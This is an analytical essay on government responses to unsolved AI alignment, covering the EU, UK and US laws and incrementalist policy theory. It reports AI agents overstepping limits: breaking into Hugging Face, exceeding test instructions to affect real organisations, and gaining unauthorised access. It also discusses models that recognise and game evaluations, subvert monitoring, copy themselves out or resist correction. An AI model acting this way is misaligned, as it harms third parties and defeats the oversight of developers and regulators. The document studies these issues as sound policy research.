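The same package gave the Institute an extra £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Some of that may pay for alignment research, so the gap could be narrower than it looks. The contrast still resembles the one between swine flu and AIDS, because officials know how to build a detection laboratory and stockpile countermeasures but cannot yet buy a method for aligning AI systems.

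British law does not require developers to let the Institute test their models, so the Institute depends on their cooperation. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. In its 2024 manifesto, the governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models.

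In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was the kind of control failure the experts had described. In a published letter, a UK parliamentary committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether they were considering statutory requirements. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

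### Europe's code and its postponed deadlines

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and "general-purpose" models that can do many tasks. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

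A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment with human intent among the possible causes. Signatories must write a safety framework, reassess it at least once a year, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it.

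Developers of general-purpose AI models must comply with the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign its voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the code, while xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

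Nobody can prove that a model will stay under control, so no method exists for passing the test in a strong sense. The code instead requires developers to look for signs of trouble, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and explain their decision. This is a familiar kind of regulation, and the EU applied it to alignment without waiting for a solution.

In 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's duties on "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, so the EU delayed the rules on problems it understood fairly well and went ahead with those that covered loss of control. Reporting on a risk is easier to start than certifying that a product is safe, which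 probably explains the order better than any special concern for alignment.

Officials can revise some parts of the Act more easily than others. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, points to provisions for updating the Act's guidelines and lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. Schiff also notes that the popularity of generative AI in late 2022 largely surprised EU officials, who had been working on AI rules for years. They adapted the draft quickly, but major changes are likely to be harder now that the Act is law.

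### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Since January 2026 they have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

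Parts of SB 53 address alignment without naming it. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

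From 2027, SB 53 requires the state's technology department to advise legislators each year on whether to update the law's definitions, and the emergency services office to publish an anonymized summary of the incidents. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53's sponsors drew on their report.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Legislators had passed a version that prohibited developers from releasing a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations, the state settled on disclosure rules close to California's, set a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, and created an office to oversee the rules. The duties begin in January 2027.

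In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require a third-party audit of AI models, according to Bailey's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026). Audits could provide an outside check that other states don't require. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. A regulator who reads only those results won't learn about risks the company chose not to test for.

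The three laws built on earlier steps. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California then required large developers to publish them, New York copied much of California's law, and Illinois added an outside check. California's threshold of 10^26 calculations had appeared in a 2023 federal order that President Trump later revoked.

Most state AI laws have aims other than alignment. Many concern faked images, hiring or the state's own software. The number of these laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 by 2024, according to figures cited in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses Lindblom's theory to study how such policies develop, and examines 49 documents from 19 states, with North Carolina as its main case. North Carolina's agencies must already keep track of the AI systems they use, but provisions for residents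 to challenge AI-assisted decisions are still advisory.

These policies are evidence that American states make AI policy in small steps. They do not show how states treat an unsolved problem like alignment, because officials know how to correct the error when a faulty algorithm causes someone to lose a benefit.

### Washington's improvised summer

President Joe Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration later renamed the federal AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

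On 2 June 2026 Trump signed a new executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, and it sets deadlines for starting the work but no date for reviewing it.

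The order is about computer security. The Congressional Research Service report *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as encoding alignment with human values, to protecting systems against threats such as cyberattacks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets. A companion memorandum from Trump requires AI systems used in national security to be "steerable, and controllable", but this is a condition for buying a system, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system meets it.

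Much of the information produced under the order is secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), there is no public definition of a covered frontier model, and the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In September 2026 the government released 132 pages of records after a legal challenge by the campaign group Protect Democracy. Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026) thought the records revealed very little.

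In early June Anthropic released Mythos 5, a model skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, and Fable 5, a restricted version for general users. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, considered it the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

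The government was apparently concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards against helping hackers. Bailey writes that the same vulnerability existed in weaker models that had been public since October 2025, and that weeks later officials had still not explained what triggered the restriction or why they lifted it. OpenAI also temporarily held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

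The Commerce Department dropped the restrictions on 30 June. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in return to find and fix security weaknesses itself, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. The government had gone from a voluntary scheme to a near-total shutdown and back to voluntary commitments in four weeks.

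Bailey calls this "vibe policymaking", a series of reactions without a clear standard or a predictable process. It superficially resembles muddling through, since officials acted on partial knowledge and quickly reversed themselves. But in Lindblom's account, officials compare each result with what they expected, and here nobody outside the government can tell what officials expected in June or what they learned.

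By the autumn of 2026, Congress had passed no law on the most advanced models, and the Senate was still working on a framework. On 16 September, after the summer's incidents, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations sent the Senate a letter asking for binding standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026).

### Announcements in November 2026

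China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The State Council had included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. China has regulated AI through narrower rules on recommendation algorithms, faked images, chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. A voluntary safety framework from September 2025 discusses losing control of AI. The November announcement imposed no duty that covers alignment, though it may lead to one.

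On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He cannot oblige them to. The UN General Assembly had already created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, which, like Bengio's group, provides evidence but does not make rules.

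On 30 November, Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July, proposed that the G-20 countries agree on principles for AI when Britain hosts their summit in November 2027. He acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act, The Straits Times reports.

### Comparing the record with the predictions

The table sorts the main measures. "Partly" in the alignment column means that a measure covers loss of control along with other risks.

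| Measure and date | Duty imposed | Information produced | Review | Addresses alignment? | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, November 2023 | None on developers | Tests of more than 30 systems | No fixed date | Partly | Incremental |
| UK Alignment Project, July 2025 | None on developers | Research findings | At later funding rounds | Yes | Incremental |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Assess and report systemic risks, under the AI Act | Reports to the AI Office, mostly confidential | At least every two years expected | Partly | Incremental |
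| California SB 53, in force January 2026 | Publish a framework and report incidents | Public frameworks and incident summaries | Yearly from 2027 | Partly | Incremental |
| New York RAISE Act, in force January 2027 | Publish a framework and report incidents | Incident reports | Yearly reports by a new office | Partly | Incremental |
| EU delay to high-risk rules, 2026 | Postpones existing duties | None | New deadlines in 2027 and 2028 | No | Incremental |
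| US order, 2 June 2026 | None on developers | Classified tests of hacking ability | No date | No | Incremental |
| US restriction on two Anthropic models, 12 to 30 June 2026 | Cut off all foreign users | No official explanation | Lifted after 18 days | No | Punctuated |
| China's legislative plan, 3 November 2026 | None yet | None yet | No date | Unclear | Too early to classify |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | None in law | Alerts, if signatories send them | No deadlines | Partly | Symbolic |
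| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November 2026 | None | None | Asks for a framework within a year | Partly | Symbolic |

This record contradicts the stronger version of the neglect hypothesis. Britain has funded alignment research, and the EU and California have required developers to report on loss of control. The measures have lasted and grown in number so far, which counts against the claim that attention soon fades. However, three years is a short test, and Biden's order lasted less than 15 months.

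The neglect hypothesis is better at explaining where the money goes. Britain's largest new AI security spending is on biosecurity, and the American order deals with hacking. In both areas, officials can pay for things such as laboratories, software patches and specialist staff. Governments seem to pay attention to AI risk as a whole but put most effort into the problems they have tools for.

As incrementalism predicts, governments have used familiar instruments and spread the work among many bodies. Testing, reporting, codes and grants were all standard methods long before anyone worried about alignment. CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* describes the EU, China, American states and dozens of other countries writing incompatible rules, and dates the fading of hopes for a single global system to 2025.

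The prediction holds up less well for revision. Governments have often changed their AI policies, but mostly for reasons other than the policies' results. The EU postponed duties before they took effect, New York weakened its bill before it became law, and Trump revoked Biden's order after winning an election. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before the main duties had begun. These changes look more like the back-and-forth that Levin and colleagues criticised than like trial and error. California's yearly reviews will be an early chance to see whether legislators change a rule because of what developers reported under it.

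The term "symbolic policy" fits the international agreements better than the domestic duties. Dismissing such agreements early is risky, because the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration also produced the scientific reports. Domestic duties can also be symbolic if nobody carries them out. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that could confirm implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements.

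The restriction on Anthropic's models was sudden and severe, which fits the pattern of punctuated change, but it concerned hacking and lasted 18 days. The July break-in at Hugging Face more closely resembled an alignment failure, yet five months later neither the United States nor Britain had passed a law in response. Budget research suggests that pressure can build for years behind procedural barriers, so a large measure could still come. If one does, researchers will need to check whether it addresses the control of AI systems or only the security of the computers those systems attack.

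### Whether the warnings caused anything

Britain's institute and Biden's order date from 2023, and the EU agreed the outline of its rules on general-purpose models that December. The first full International AI Safety Report came out more than a year later, nine days after Trump revoked Biden's order, so it cannot have caused any of these decisions. However, many of the same scientists had been giving officials similar advice in other ways.

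There is some evidence of influence on later measures. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the 2025 report in a letter explaining the AI Security Institute's role. He wrote that governments had to consider possible risks from AI models themselves as well as from malicious people using them. The letter shows that Kyle found the report useful in justifying the Institute, which already existed, but not that he would have decided anything differently without it.

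The EU's code is linked more directly to the international report, because Bengio chaired the report while helping lead the experts who drafted the code's safety chapter. The ideas in the two documents plainly have a common source. But the AI Act had already required a code on systemic risks, so Bengio influenced only what the code covered.

Burnham quoted the Institute's letter to a parliamentary committee the day after it was dated, which is good evidence that the letter affected what he said. His office reported that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated, so he was already concerned, perhaps because he had heard the Institute's conclusions privately or because of a cyberattack on the pensions ministry the previous week.

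British and American officials had access to the same reports, but Britain funded alignment research while the American government moved its attention towards security. The warning alone evidently did not determine how a government responded. Party politics, the presence of the largest AI companies and rivalry with China are all plausible reasons for the difference. Because every comparable government received the warning, comparing them can't show what one would have done without it.

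Isolating the effect of the word "unsolved" is harder still. Officials heard that alignment was unsolved at the same time as they heard that AI might be dangerous, often from the same people. Some may have acted because of the danger, despite having no remedy, and others may have held back because they doubted the danger. The best available comparison is within a single budget, such as Britain's in October 2026, where alignment competed with biosecurity. Even there, biosecurity had older institutions and more advocates, and memories of the Covid-19 pandemic were recent. Internal papers might show whether officials considered a larger alignment programme and rejected it because they had nothing proven to fund.

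## Whether small steps suit AI alignment

Governments have mostly responded to warnings about AI alignment with small steps. Such steps work best when officials can undo them, see their results in time, survive their errors and keep up with the problem. People who study AI disagree about whether alignment meets each of these four conditions, and about whether anyone could ever finish solving it.

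### Wicked, tame or both

Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, sorted the policy problems that AI creates into three classes. Holding algorithms accountable was an ordinary wicked problem. Mass job losses and the military use of AI were super wicked, like climate change. Policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can, was in a class of its own.

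Gruetzemacher found all four super wicked features in this last problem. Time was running out, since most surveyed experts expected AGI within 100 years. No intergovernmental body was responsible for making it safe. People who worried about AI kept buying products that paid for its development. And early versions would improve life so much that people were unlikely to give them up for long-term safety. The problems also affected one another. Mass unemployment, for example, might bring to power a government that abandoned earlier agreements on AI safety. Gruetzemacher thought AI harder than climate change in one respect, because some would not gain from cooperating on AI as everyone does from cooperating on the climate.

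This describes the politics well, but a technical problem can have an answer even when the politics around it are messy. *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) applies Rittel and Webber's ten properties of wicked problems to AGI itself. Researchers cannot agree on what general intelligence is, even in people, so the problem has no definitive formulation. Someone who sees AGI as an engineering problem will look for advances in computing, while someone who sees it as an ethical problem will try to match the system's behaviour to human values.

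Doker recommends open-ended rules that regulators keep revising. This is hard to reconcile with two of the ten properties, that every attempt at a solution is irreversible and that the planner has no right to be wrong. If both hold for every measure, regulators cannot revise their way to a better policy. Doker's answer is to gain experience before anyone builds AGI, because regulators may lack the time and expertise afterwards. This advice is consistent if early steps are easier to correct than late ones.

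A more radical argument is that "solving alignment" is a category mistake. On this view, alignment is like a good marriage or peace between countries, which people have to keep maintaining. Users, developers, governments and humanity as a whole want different things from AI, and what they want will change, so there is no single set of wishes for a system to match.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) borrows a framework that economists use when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent. Delegation to an AI system can go wrong in three ways: developers may give the system a goal that only approximates what they want, people may be unable to see or check what it is doing, and the people it affects may want different things from it. Police software trained on old arrest records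 can fail in all three ways, because arrests are a poor proxy for crime, the software's errors are hard to see, and the neighbourhoods that suffer from them have the least power to correct them. LaCroix concludes that technical design alone cannot solve alignment, and that institutions have to keep deciding how aligned a system must be, for whom, and what to give up for it.

Many technical researchers avoid the question of whose wishes count by defining alignment more narrowly. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. On this definition, many of the important questions have factual answers, such as whether the system hides abilities from its testers or would let its operators shut it down. People who disagree about politics could still agree that a model had lied to them.

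That makes the narrow problem look tame in Rittel and Webber's sense, like finding the structure of an unknown compound, except that a tame problem needs a way to check the answer and this one doesn't have one yet. Chemists can test a proposed structure, but nobody has a reliable test of what an AI system is trying to do when it is more capable than its testers. The narrow problem probably has an answer that people could check in principle.

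The two camps mostly address different parts of LaCroix's scheme. The first two failures are largely technical, and the third is political and may never go away. The technical failures come first in one sense, because agreeing on a system's goals achieves little if the system does not pursue them. A technical solution would be a reason to stop taking small steps on that part of the problem, but the political part would need them indefinitely. Until someone finds a technical solution, governments have to manage both parts, so the four conditions are a better guide than the label "wicked" to whether small steps suit alignment.

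### A first error that nobody can correct

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case against learning by trial and error in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people can find an AI system's flaws and retrain it while it is too weak to defeat them, but that a later system will be strong enough to stop anyone from correcting it.

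Developers can do all their testing in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second. Systems in the second period will differ from earlier ones in ways that developers cannot fully predict. Most obviously, resistance would succeed, which gives a badly aligned system a reason to try it. Engineers usually discover such differences by failing and trying again, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first failure here would kill everyone. They compare the task to building a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

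The main reply is that weaker systems give people practice, and two incidents in 2026 are examples. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The Institute published a report on the incident, and internet access is no longer standard in its tests of this kind. OpenAI made a larger correction after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August it announced that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

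In both cases people survived an error and changed what they did. But the Institute's correction made the next test safer without changing the model's tendency to exceed its instructions. It shows that people can learn to handle weak systems more carefully, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's doubt that lessons from weak systems hold for strong ones.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *t* be the probability that the lessons carry over to the first system able to resist correction. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2% if they do and 50% if they do not. The total risk is then:

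0.02*t* + 0.5(1 − *t*)

This comes to about 7% if *t* is 90%, and 26% if *t* is 50%. More practice of the same kind might cut the 2% to 1%, but that would lower the total by less than one percentage point in either case. Practice helps much more if it raises *t*, for example by showing how models change as they become more capable.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. One limitation it lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If they did, experience with earlier models would be a poor guide when it mattered most.

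As with nuclear reactors, a good safety record can mislead even without a sudden change. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches before its loss in 1986 helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

Defenders of gradual progress can answer that if each system is only slightly more capable than the last, little will change between one and the next. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that some system must still be the first that people cannot correct, however small the step to it. The defenders' best response is that such a system would have only a slight advantage, and that people might contain it with the help of other AI systems. The two sides disagree about how quickly a small advantage would become decisive, and nobody has good evidence about that.

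Some outcomes also fall between a harmless mistake and extinction. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but fails to improve itself. People would survive that error, though nobody could be sure of undoing it. If the first serious failures look like this, the world is much better suited to trial and error than the one Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Even so, Mengesha warns that learning by doing may become undesirable or impossible for institutions as failures grow more severe and leave less time to respond.

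AI policies can be easier to reverse than the release of AI systems. A legislature can repeal a reporting rule within a year or so, but it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that define it. Small policy steps on alignment are mostly easy to undo, though that helps little if the harm comes from taking too few of them.

### Results that arrive in time

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI systems, reviewed the claim in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and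 alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. Still, the doubt about detection matters more for a policy of small steps than the reassuring conclusion does. If models are safe only because they are weak, that conclusion will stop being true as they improve, and officials who rely on the same methods may not notice.

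A test can fail because the model recognises it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a test catches 90% of misaligned models without ever raising a false alarm. A clean result then cuts the probability of danger from 10% to about 1%. But if misaligned models usually recognise the test and behave well, it might catch only 10% of them, and a clean result would cut the probability only to about 9%. The regulator would see the same clean result in both cases. Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

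Results can also come late because nobody has looked in the right place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August it realised that the search had missed a set of records, which contained a fourth case, from January. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had configured the test wrongly. The company had been unable to learn from this error for about seven months because it did not know about it.

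The same episode also supports the optimistic case. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, of which an automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for one of Anthropic's models to review, and the company found nothing else as serious. Pesticide regulators had to wait decades for arsenic to build up in the soil, whereas an AI developer can keep a written record of nearly everything its systems do and search it again when a new worry comes up. Searching these records works for errors that leave a recognisable trace, but less well when a model is careful about what it writes down or when the reviewing model has the same flaws.

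Developers may also have evidence that outsiders cannot use. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research too quickly for people to manage. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR saw far more internal data for this work. But before METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An official reading the public version would learn METR's conclusion but could not check most of the reasoning.

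METR (2026) sees a way to get results sooner, arguing in a progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for misalignment than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. Developers use their models internally before release, so a review at release can miss the period when a misaligned model could first do harm.

### Forecasts and the speed of lawmaking

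On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its AI forecasts much earlier. Everyone who wrote the update expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

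Other forecasters expect full automation to take longer. In a debate later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI until it surpasses every human expert, would happen before 2029.

Laws change slowly by either standard. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but it could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. California moved faster, but its yearly reviews of SB 53 do not start until 2027. If the first review recommended a change at the start of that year and legislators passed it in the autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI could replace the best AI researchers before that first revision took effect. On Erdil's median estimate, legislators would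 have time for about a dozen revisions.

The disagreement matters less than these dates suggest, because even Erdil's forecast leaves roughly a one-in-five chance that legislators will get only one revision. Neither forecast is reliable enough to plan around. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast by a year or more in a single update and could change it again in either direction. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that the OECD found too little evidence to rule out either a plateau or continued acceleration by 2030. Xavier concludes that rules should be usable whether progress slows, continues or speeds up.

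AI companies can act more quickly than legislatures. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports his announcement that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That wait can expose only flaws that appear within 14 days, and the January incident took seven months to come to light. Anthropic set both periods itself and could shorten them.

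Unlike the other conditions, such as whether a disaster would be survivable, pace is something people can change directly, because developers can choose to train the next model later. In 1974, a pause gave regulators of recombinant DNA time to write and test rules. A pause on AI would be harder to organise, because far more money is at stake and developers in several countries would have to join.

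### Rules that produce evidence

Some researchers accept that governments know too little to regulate AI well, and want the first rules to help them learn more. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

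The 15 objectives include registering the most advanced models with the government, assessing their risks, having outsiders assess them too, documenting how to shut them down, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In a February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions, the EU fully met nine of the objectives, and Britain met only one, by having an AI institute.

Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence to appear on its own is a mistake, because companies choose what to disclose and the resulting evidence is biased. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers also commonly advise firms not to put known dangers in writing, since a court might later see the document. A duty to document would remove that choice and let courts compare one developer's precautions with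 another's. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

Their opponents include Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who argued in 2024 that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" policies only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. The two positions are closer than they sound, because registering a model commits a government to very little. They mainly disagree about whether process rules would stay modest. Developers fear that documents they have to write will later be used to justify liability or bans. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that policy should respond to evidence.

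Process rules are mainly meant to secure timely results, and they are easy to reverse. A developer can report only what its tests detect, so a disclosure rule is limited by any weakness in those tests. The published version may also leave out what matters, as METR's did. Casper and colleagues would give governments the full documents and the public a redacted copy, which helps if the government employs people who can interpret them. Even when evidence arrives, it has no effect unless someone is required to act on it.

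### Triggers, reviews and resilience

Adaptive risk management is meant to make that action automatic. In Xavier's version, public bodies would decide in advance how to respond if certain abilities or incidents appear, for example by restricting access, ordering an independent review or suspending a system. They would review their rules every three or six months and classify each use of AI partly by how easily people could reverse an error. An agency might let a system draft letters with light supervision but keep a person in charge of decisions about benefits.

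Reviews this frequent address the problem of pace. A six-monthly cycle starting in January 2027 would allow two reviews before California's first amendment could take effect. Classifying uses by reversibility keeps officials from using systems they are still learning about where errors would be riskiest. But Xavier wrote the framework for public bodies that use AI, and it would do little to control a model inside the company that built it. Xavier also acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework. The larger weakness is that a rule triggered when a model crosses a threshold is useless if nobody notices. Anthropic had such a threshold, and METR could say only that it was plausible the July models had crossed it.

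Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on what happens after something goes wrong. In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to adapt to it slowly, which will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence will follow. They call for institutional reform and describe resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

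Mengesha finds a similar problem in developers' safety policies, which concentrate on preventing failures and offer little guidance for when prevention fails. A crisis could therefore be the first time that the companies, cloud providers and agencies involved discuss what each would do. Other fields have agreed on responses in advance. For example, the International Health Regulations require countries to report signs of an outbreak within a fixed time. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file dated plans of the form "if this happens, we will do that". An authority would look for gaps between the plans and run drills, and an organisation that failed to carry out its plan could forfeit a bond.

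Resilience is meant to make errors survivable, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is impossible in alignment. It helps with the failures that have happened so far, such as break-ins and misconfigured tests, and would help with an escaped model that people could contain. It would help much less against a system that could defeat any response, so the case for relying on resilience depends on Kapoor and his co-authors being right about the pace of AI's effects. Preparation may also go unfunded because, as Mengesha observes, everyone benefits from it while a few organisations bear its cost, so each has a reason to leave it to the others.

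### Limits on capability

OpenAI proposed a more direct way to keep errors survivable. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew and as people became more capable, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would keep the limits even if alignment succeeded, because people might still be unable to control a perfectly aligned system that was far beyond their understanding.

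Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested setting limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If a model gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower figure means better prediction. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Under Pachocki's plan, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

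This is a form of incrementalism in which each small step must wait for the results of the last. If monitoring stopped improving, the models would stop improving too, which would meet the condition that the problem changes no faster than the response. The plan also has an advantage over the thresholds in current laws, which count the calculations used in training. Developers keep finding ways to get more from each calculation, so a model below the legal threshold this year may be more capable than one above it last year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought perplexity a much better measure than computing power for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

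Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, which does not affect loss, developers reward a model for good results, for instance on coding or science problems.

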